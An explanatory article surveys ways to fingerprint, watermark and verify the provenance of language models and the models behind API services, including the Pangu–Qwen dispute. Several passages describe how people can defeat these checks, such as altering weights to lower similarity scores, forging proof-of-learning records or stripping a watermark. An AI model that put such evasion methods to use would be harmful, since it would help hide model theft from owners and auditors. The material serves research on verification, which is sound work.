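where *s*ᵢ is the signature of block *i* in one model and *t*ᵢ is the signature of its partner in the other. A model scores 1 against itself, and unrelated models score close to 0. The checker treats two models as related if they score higher than any independently trained model does against the original.

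The multiplication in step 1 gives the same *M* even if a thief reorders or rescales the intermediate values. Each number in *M* is a sum with one term for each intermediate value, and each term is a weight from *Q* times a weight from *P*. Reordering the intermediate values only changes the order of the terms. If the thief multiplies some weights in *P* by 10 and divides the matching weights in *Q* by 10, the changes cancel out. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the intermediate values in fine-tuned versions of four public models with 7 or 8 billion weights, their score changed by less than one ten-millionth, while a direct comparison of the weights lost about 95% of its signal.

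Training tends to produce a strong diagonal in *M*, usually of negative numbers, even in unrelated models. Step 2 removes this shared pattern. Suppose *d* is 2, and a block gives the rows (−4, 1) and (−1, −4) in one model and (−4, 1) and (1, −4) in an unrelated one. Without step 2, their similarity would be 0.94, almost all of it due to the −4s. Step 2 changes the rows to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the second, which reduces the similarity to zero. The effect is smaller in real models, where *M* has far more numbers off the diagonal. In tests on small language models, this step reduced the average similarity of independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

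Those small models had about 30 million weights each. Models derived from them by fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation scored at least 0.855, even with 70% of the weights pruned, while unrelated models scored at most 0.004. Thakur and Khoury also tested public relatives of Meta's Llama 2. Two fine-tuned versions scored over 0.99. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336, but this was still far above the scores of seven independently trained models with the same architecture, which were at most 0.0004.

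The results are less reassuring when someone tries to defeat the test. Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights of a small network to lower its score. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated network increased the small network's error by only 1.5%, and getting it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. Many thieves would accept a model that was 1.5% worse. The attack may be harder on a large language model, but nobody has reported trying it on one. The method also can't compare models with different numbers of layers, so a thief could avoid it by removing a layer.

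### Why unrelated models look alike

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can compare models of different depths. For one matrix in each layer, the method calculates roughly how many independent directions the matrix substantially uses. It then divides the layers into eight groups from first to last and averages the results in each group, so every model has a fingerprint of eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the square of the correlation between their fingerprints.

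This worked perfectly on 29 pairs of models, including one in which somebody had removed 6 of the model's 32 layers. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with a similarity threshold of 0.9, it detected 27 of 30 related pairs but also flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. If the eight numbers were random, a similarity above 0.9 would occur only about three times in 10,000. The higher rate of 4 in 90 suggests that the numbers tend to rise and fall similarly from the first layer to the last, even in models that share no weights.

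Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found the same problem in methods that compare two models' internal states on the same prompts. Part of the problem was a statistical error in a popular similarity measure. With 200 prompts and internal states of 8,192 numbers each, the measure gives two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, while a corrected formula gives 0.001.

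The correction wasn't enough, because seven models with no common ancestor still had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training must have made the models more alike. This is plausible, since developers train their models on similar text to do the same task. Three published methods that rely on this kind of similarity wrongly matched 71% to 100% of unrelated pairs at a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would help, but some unrelated pairs are more alike than some related ones.

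Tang and colleagues instead measure how each layer changes the model's internal state. Their main measurement is the relative size of the change, |*h*′ − *h*| / |*h*|, where *h* is the state before the layer and *h*′ the state after it. They also record how this differs from the previous layer's value and how far the state has moved from its starting point. For each layer, they subtract the average over all 200 prompts, much as Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal. This leaves only the variation between prompts.

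In tests on 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions, the method made no mistakes on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The researchers also tried to defeat it by training two models to look different from their originals. The attack worked completely on the attacker's own prompts but failed on the owner's private ones, where the similarity stayed above the threshold. The owner's prompts therefore have to remain secret. An owner who published them to prove a case would make the next theft easier to hide, so it would be better to have an independent expert run the test.

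### Fingerprints from refusals

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model does this as a fingerprint. They give it about 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. At each layer, they average the internal state over each set and calculate

*r* = (*a* − *b*) / |*a* − *b*|,

where *a* is the average for harmful prompts and *b* the average for harmless ones. This "refusal vector" is the direction in which the model's state shifts when it reads a harmful request. They average the vectors from the middle layers, scale the result to length 1 and compare it with other models' vectors.

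The test set contained 76 models derived from six base models by quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The method matched every one to the right base model. But it always chose one of the six, so the test couldn't show whether it would wrongly match a model from another family. Xu and Sheng suggest reporting no match when the score is below 0.2. With this threshold, the method correctly rejected every pairing of eight independently trained models, but they chose the threshold after seeing those models' scores.

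Pruning badly damages this fingerprint. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 had a similarity of only about 0.3 with other descendants of the same model, and none of the 76 test models was pruned. In two models altered to stop them refusing requests, the similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, well above the suggested threshold. Those alterations weren't meant to hide the models' lineage, and Xu and Sheng haven't tested the method against deliberate attempts to erase the fingerprint.

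This fingerprint comes from a model's behaviour, but the checker can't identify the model from its answers alone and also needs access to its internal states. A company that rents out a stolen model over the internet would be unlikely to provide that access.

### A watermark in the last sentence

A watermark can overcome this problem. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) describes PROSE, a method that hides a watermark in the way a model ends its answers to a certain kind of question, such as school maths problems. The owner picks four secret sentence structures. Two sentences have the same structure if software that analyses meaning finds the same relations in both, as it does in "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added". The owner then fine-tunes the model on 500 maths answers that end with these structures,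 mixed with 500 ordinary examples so that the model doesn't use these endings in other subjects.

To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new maths questions and counts how many answers end with one of the secret structures. Sun and colleagues tested three unmarked models and found no matches in 100 answers from any of them. Statistically, this means that an unmarked model's true rate is probably below 2.95%, or about 3 answers in 100. They then added a margin to keep the chance of a false accusation below 0.1%:

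2.95 + √(100/2 × ln 1,000) = 21.5.

A model therefore needs at least 22 matches to count as marked. The marked models usually had more than 90.

Sun and colleagues report that PROSE succeeded in all 57 cases, which covered 19 test conditions for each of three models with 3 or 7 billion weights. Ten conditions changed only the instructions given to the model or the way it picked its words. Three reworded the question, or translated the question or the answer into French and back. Only the remaining six changed the weights, two by quantisation and four by pruning. In separate tests on one of the models, the watermark also survived fine-tuning on four datasets.

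The evidence on false positives is much weaker. None of the three unmarked models was flagged, but Sun and colleagues had used the same three to set the threshold. In a medical version of PROSE, unmarked models matched the secret structures in 6 to 10 answers out of 100, so that version should have a higher threshold.

Sun and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the secret structures, and left it to future work. An attacker might not even need to know them, because PROSE examines only the last sentence of each answer. Anyone who guessed this could use a program to replace that sentence with just the number.

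### Screening 10,000 models

| Method | Derived models detected | Unrelated models flagged | Did anyone try to defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | 21 of 21 small models; 3 of 3 relatives of Llama 2 | 0 of 24; 0 of 7 | Yes, successfully, on a small network |
| He and colleagues | 27 of 30 pairs | 4 of 90 pairs | Yes, on one pair, with some success |
| Tang and colleagues | 98 of 98 pairs | 0 of 672 pairs | Yes, on two models, without success |
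| Xu and Sheng | 76 of 76 matched to the right family | None among eight base models | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 57 of 57 cases | 0 of 3 models | Not by anyone who knew the secret |

The attack on He and colleagues' method altered the weights and lowered the similarity to 0.891, just under the 0.9 threshold. The altered model was about 3% worse at predicting text.

A low false-positive rate can still lead to many false accusations if someone screens a large number of models. Suppose a hub checks 10,000 models for copies of one company's model, and 5 of them really are copies. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test also flags about 10 of the 9,995 innocent ones. Even if it catches all 5 copies, the share of flagged models that are copies is only

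5 / (5 + 10) = 1/3.

At the rates He and colleagues measured on their larger set, the hub would flag about 444 models that were not copies and four or five that were. Only about 1% of the flagged models would be copies.

Tang and colleagues found no false positives in 672 pairs, but a test with a true false-positive rate of 0.45% would have about a 5% chance of doing as well, and it would wrongly flag about 45 in 10,000 unrelated models. The pairs also reuse the same seven model families, so they are weaker evidence than 672 independent comparisons. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need roughly 3,000 independent comparisons with no false positives. PROSE's limit of 0.1% is a calculation that assumes the 100 answers are roughly independent, and nobody has measured it on thousands of models.

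The same result is much more conclusive if there is already a good reason to suspect a particular model. If an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a former employee's model is a copy, a match with a 0.1% false-positive rate raises this to 99.9%. But the investigator should decide in advance which original to compare the suspect model with, because comparing it with 200 well-known models gives about an 18% chance of at least one false match.

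A hub could give flagged models a different test before accusing anybody. If the new test had a 1% false-positive rate and its errors were unrelated to those of the original test, it would probably clear all 10 innocent models. But two fingerprints might well flag the same innocent models if both are sensitive to patterns that training produces in every model. Checking for a watermark would be more independent, provided the owner had added one.

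### Which model came first, and who had permission

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model comes first in the comparison. If two models score 0.98, either could derive from the other, or both could derive from an unpublished third model. Release dates help but aren't conclusive, because a thief can release a stolen model before its owner does.

A watermark can be better evidence of which model came first. Before releasing a model, the owner could put a hash of the watermark's secret sentence structures in a public log. If the same structures later turn up in someone else's model, the log shows that the owner had chosen them by that date. A thief could add another watermark to the stolen copy, but it wouldn't be in the owner's original.

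Similarity also can't show whether someone had permission to use a model. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against the base model, and a stolen copy with the same amount of fine-tuning would probably score about the same. To tell them apart, an investigator has to read the licence and find out who agreed to it.

### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student starts from fresh weights, it can pick up much of the teacher's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. Thakur and Khoury trained students this way, and the students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no more than unrelated models did. The low scores correctly reflect that the students didn't inherit their teachers' weights, but they wouldn't help a company show that a competitor had copied its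 model's abilities.

Many student models start from existing weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from DeepSeek's own R1 model. He et al. found a similarity of 0.985 between this student and another Qwen model. Their method correctly identifies where the weights came from but does not show that R1 was the teacher.

PROSE can detect some distillation because the watermark is in the answers. Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a marked model. When 50 of the answers were to maths questions, the student used the secret structures in 57 of 100 test answers, above the detection threshold of 22. With no maths questions, PROSE failed to detect the distillation. Five other watermarks they tested failed at every proportion of maths questions, up to 80%.

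Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the student's developer had queried the marked model. If other people had posted enough of its maths answers online, the developer could have collected them by accident along with other training text.

### Pangu and Qwen

In 2025 these methods became part of a public dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", which means its layers contain many small networks and it uses only some of them for each piece of text. Qwen2.5-14B uses all its weights every time. A developer can turn a model like this into a mixture of experts by copying parts of its layers and training the result further, which is known as upcycling.

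The accusers measured how widely the weights in each layer are spread around their average, and compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. The patterns were very similar, both in the attention part of each layer, which relates words to each other, and in three matrices from the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. As a control, the accusers compared Qwen2.5-14B with an older mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba and found substantial differences. They considered it extremely unlikely that Pangu's similarity to Qwen arose by chance.

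Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation that July. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that the architecture contained important innovations of its own. It also said it had followed the licence terms for the open-source code it used.

Later research weakens the accusers' case. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested the same fingerprint on pairs of public models. It correctly gave high scores to models with a common base. But the scores of independently trained models overlapped noticeably with those of different-sized models from the same series, so the fingerprint doesn't measure relatedness very precisely. Chen and colleagues instead propose a similar measure, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer. It gives higher scores to models from the same series than to models from different developers, even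 though the models in a series differ in size and each has its own weights. A similar training recipe can apparently produce similar patterns. If Huawei's engineers had followed Alibaba's published methods closely, that might explain part of the match.

The accusers' argument is also partly circular. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Yoon and colleagues present the match as confirmation that their fingerprint survives even this much further training, but that assumes Pangu derives from Qwen, which the fingerprint was supposed to establish.

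Still, Huawei's general denial doesn't explain the similarity. The models use different tokenizers, which is slight evidence in Huawei's favour, but a developer can replace a tokenizer and retrain the model. On balance, the published evidence justifies suspicion but isn't conclusive. A better test would compare the weights themselves, not just their spread, and would include many independently trained models of about the same size to show how often such a match occurs by chance.

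Even if Huawei copied the model, that might have been legal. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and distribute the result if they keep the required notices. The dispute is mainly about whether Huawei described its own model's origins honestly, and Huawei could defend its account more convincingly with records saved during training, if it kept them.

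## Proof of how a model was trained and which model answers a query

Suppose Huawei did save copies of Pangu's weights throughout training. The earliest copy would be the most useful, because random starting weights would count strongly against the claim that Pangu came from Qwen. But Huawei could have made up the copies after the dispute began, so an outsider would need to check that training leads from each copy to the next.

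### Rerunning parts of the training

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each meant to make the model do slightly better on a batch of examples. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers keep a record of this process. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, in files called checkpoints, along with the settings, the order of the examples and a hash of each batch.

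A checker loads one checkpoint, reruns the steps up to the next one with the same data and settings, and compares the results. The segment passes if

|*W*′ − *W*| ≤ δ,

where *W* is the saved checkpoint, *W*′ is the checker's version and δ is a tolerance. The check needs a tolerance because GPUs and their software introduce tiny random differences, even when everything else is the same.

These differences add up. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier and measured errors against the distance between two independently trained models. Rerunning a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance, while rerunning the whole training with the same starting weights and data order gave about 96%. A full rerun would therefore hardly distinguish an honest record from an unrelated model. It would also take as much computation as the original training, an objection raised in *What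 does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs. So the checker reruns only a few short segments.

The checker also tests whether the starting weights look random. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, seven or fewer steps of training made the weights fail this test, on average. A trainer who starts from an existing model has to supply a record for that model too. If Huawei had started from Qwen, an honest record would show it.

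Jia and colleagues argued in 2021 that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Later that year, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues forged records for small image models. The forgeries passed the check and took less computation than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included most of the original designers, found that a checker could stop this attack by rerunning shorter segments. But they then created forgeries that took much less computation and worked whatever segment length the checker chose.

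Fang and colleagues blamed the forgeries on two compromises that make the check practical: it tolerates some error and reruns only some of the training steps. A tolerance that depended on the size of each update stopped all the forgeries known at the time. But they concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training works. A record that passes is evidence of honest training, but it is much weaker than the evidence a valid digital signature gives of who signed a file.

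### Fixing the order of the data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop people from claiming a model they didn't pay to train. But a developer who wants to hide forbidden training data may be willing to spend more than an honest trainer would. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data.

Their first measure stops the trainer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. Before training, the trainer hashes every example and combines the hashes into one value:

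seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*),

where *H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the examples and *r* is a number that the trainer picks. A public random-number generator then turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one letter in one document would give a completely different order, so it is very hard to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

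The second measure relies on the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For each example, the checker calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss averages 3.2 on unseen text and is 3.0 on the example, the memorisation is 0.2. This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example. The checker can look for the jump without rerunning any training.

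Choi and colleagues tested this on a language model with 124 million weights. The tests exposed false records made by joining two training runs or by calculating checkpoints partway between two real ones. They could also distinguish an honest segment from one in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. Testing 1% of the examples would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the checker decided to rerun.

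Undeclared data is harder to find, because the checker can't test whether a model has memorized a document the checker has never seen. Rerunning the right segment would reveal a fairly large addition, but a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected. The method therefore can't rule out a backdoor or the use of a particular copyrighted book.

It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody can hash the data from those attempts before training starts. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

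The trainer also has to show the checker the data, weights and code, which few companies would do willingly. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### A record signed during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking into the training run. A recording program runs alongside the training software and signs a record of every step. Each record contains a hash of the data and short summaries of the model's state before and after the step. The records form a chain in which the summary after one step must match the summary before the next, so the trainer can't simply swap in different weights between steps.

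The program also reruns a random 1% of the steps as training proceeds. If *k* steps are false, the chance that it reruns at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^*k*.

The chance that random checks find at least one false step is about 95% if there are 300 but only about 10% if there are ten. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system detected almost every attempt to use enough undeclared data to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly through training, which gives random checks the best chance of finding one.

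Recording added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2 billion weights, the largest tested. Purely cryptographic proofs of training are much slower. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights.

Unlike a cryptographic proof, the faster system is vulnerable if the trainer can alter or imitate the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own computer. The program's code is scrambled to make both hard, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't do either. This seems reasonable for their intended use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government checking a hostile developer would need stronger protection.

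If the trainer publishes the data and the model, anyone can check whether a document was used in training. If the trainer publishes only the weights, outsiders can still check that the questions from a given test were not in the training data. A trainer who claims that a model scored 82% on a public exam could use this check to show that the model hadn't seen the answers.

### Training inside protected hardware

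Attested training replaces the scrambled program with hardware protection. The training program runs in a part of the processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. When training ends, the processor signs a statement containing hashes of

- the training program;
- the starting weights;
- the training data;
- the final weights.

The processor's maker has certified the key that signs the statement, so the statement links a hardware identity to a model hash. Someone who downloads the model can hash the weights, find the same value in the statement, and conclude that this processor produced them by running this program on this data. They don't have to rerun the program or see the data.

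A GPU's own attestation isn't enough to prove how a model was trained, because it covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the training program. The protected program on the CPU would have to check each GPU's report before sending that GPU any data. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, so the final statement would depend on many reports.

The hardware would also certify a training run that its maker describes falsely. If a maker claims to have used only licensed medical journals but adds pirated textbooks to the folder, the processor correctly hashes those too, and an auditor would have to inspect the folder to find them. If the training program plants a backdoor, the statement still contains the program's correct hash, and somebody has to read the code to find the backdoor.

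Without a record of the starting weights, a thief could load a stolen model, train it for one step and get a valid statement for the result. An attacker with a key extracted from a processor, as in the TEE.fail attack, could sign a statement about training that never happened.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a simpler chain of signed records. One record covers a hash of the training data, and another covers a hash of the weights and refers to the first. As with other signed claims about a model, users have to take the maker's word that it trained the model on that data. The sample data record also states that all the data is licensed and that screening flagged no poisoned documents, but the maker fills in both entries.

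### Comparing a service's answers with a known model

Many people use models only through a network service, so they never have a file to hash. The service's reply may include a model name, but the provider can put any name there, so the name is an unauthenticated identifier, like the serial number on a sticker. A provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the one it advertises.

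If the advertised model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy and compare its answers with the service's. The answers won't be identical, because models choose their words partly at random. One method, the model equality test, measures how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position:

difference = (match within service) + (match within reference) − 2 × (match between the two).

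If answers from the same source match in 40% of positions and answers from different sources match in 30%, the difference is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If both sources run the same model, the difference should be close to zero.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different comparison. The auditor sends each prompt to the service once and generates, say, 100 answers with the reference model. The auditor then ranks all 101 answers by how likely the reference model is to produce them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. Across many prompts, too many answers near the bottom suggest a different model.

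Small changes to a model and occasional substitutions are hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the model equality test to services that used 8-bit copies of the advertised models. The test detected the change less than 20% of the time for smaller models. It detected the change more often for larger models, but did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy.

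Honest providers also run the same model differently. They may make its word choices more or less random, discourage repetition or add hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. For each answer, they calculate

*z* = Σ(*s* − *h*) / √Σ*v*,

where *s* is how surprising the advertised model finds each token, *h* is the surprise it would expect on average, and *v* is the variance of that surprise. They first adjust for the service's level of randomness, which affects the whole batch, and then count the answers with *z* above 3.

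If *z* followed a bell curve, only about one honest answer in 740 would score that high. Unusual but legitimate settings produce more high scores, so for ordinary requests to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers flag a service only if more than 5 answers in 200 exceed the limit. If the provider replaces 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the other model, and at least six answers in the batch must exceed the limit for the service to be flagged.

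The table gives the detection rates for different substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, based on answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 100 requests | 10% replaced, 200 requests | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
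| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 19% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model, the previous release of Qwen3.8-27B, served by different companies. The developer's version was almost undetectable even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. Passing this audit therefore doesn't rule out substitution by a closely related model.

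Mei and colleagues also tested 26 services that they classed as honest, running either Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. Even for the service with the highest rate, two audits in a row with fresh prompts would both raise false alarms only about 0.5% of the time. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

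An alarm doesn't always mean that the provider switched models. A Qwen service that openly adds its own instructions to every request failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Some services that ran Gemma at 4-bit precision also failed often. Whether a customer should call the 4-bit version a different model depends on what the provider promised.

In the researchers' comparison, the model equality test and the rank test never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. The researchers had adapted both tests to accept the same range of honest settings, so this doesn't show how well the original tests would work in the conditions they were designed for. The researchers also simulated the substitutions by mixing real answers from the cheaper models into answers they generated themselves. A dishonest provider might try to recognise auditors and give them the genuine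 model, so auditors have good reason to use prompts that look like ordinary requests.

All three tests need a copy of the advertised model, which is their biggest limitation. Customers can't run them on a model whose weights are secret, although the model's maker could use them to audit a reseller.

### Signing each answer

Under Sharif's draft, the service would sign every answer. The signature covers hashes of the question, the answer and the model's weights, along with the time and a number that the service never reuses. The customer checks the signature with the service's public key and can compare the weights' hash with the one the model's maker published. A reseller who secretly used a cheaper model couldn't produce the original provider's signature, and the customer would know after one answer instead of 200.

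If the original provider controls the signing key, it could still lie by generating an answer with a cheap model and signing it together with the expensive model's hash. Storing the key in a secure chip doesn't help if the chip signs whatever the provider sends it.

Attested serving could prevent this. A protected program would load the weights, hash them, create the signing key and use it to sign only answers from those weights. The customer would check the hardware's report on that program once and could then rely on the key. Sharif's deployment record includes a report from an Nvidia H100, but that report alone doesn't show which weights the GPU has loaded.

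The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. This version expired on 2 October 2026. Sharif wrote in March that no production service signed its answers this way.

### What each method requires

| Method | Who must cooperate | What to keep from training | What a checker can establish later |
|---|---|---|---|
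| Proof-of-learning | The trainer | Checkpoints, data, data order and settings | Whether selected segments can be reproduced |
| Proof-of-training-data | The trainer, from before training starts | The same, plus the number used in the seed | Whether the model trained on the declared data, but not whether there were small additions |
| Training witnesses | The trainer, who runs the recording program | The signed chain and the starting state | Whether particular data was in the training, if the recording program is intact |
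| Attested training | The trainer and the hardware maker | The signed statement, and the data if anyone is to inspect it | Which program and data produced the weights |
| Statistical audit | Nobody at the service, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights | Nothing | Whether a batch of answers fits the advertised model |
| Signed answers | The service | A published hash of the weights | Which model the service claims produced an answer |
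| Attested serving | The service and the hardware maker | A published hash of the weights | Which weights produced an answer |

Most models in circulation have no public training records, and nobody can create trustworthy ones now. Thakur and Khoury give this as a reason for comparing the weights themselves. Of the four ways to prove how a model was trained, Huawei might still be able to use only proof-of-learning for Pangu, and only if it saved enough checkpoints and data. Researchers have forged proof-of-learning records, so Huawei's case would be stronger if it had published a hash of its record before anyone accused it of copying.
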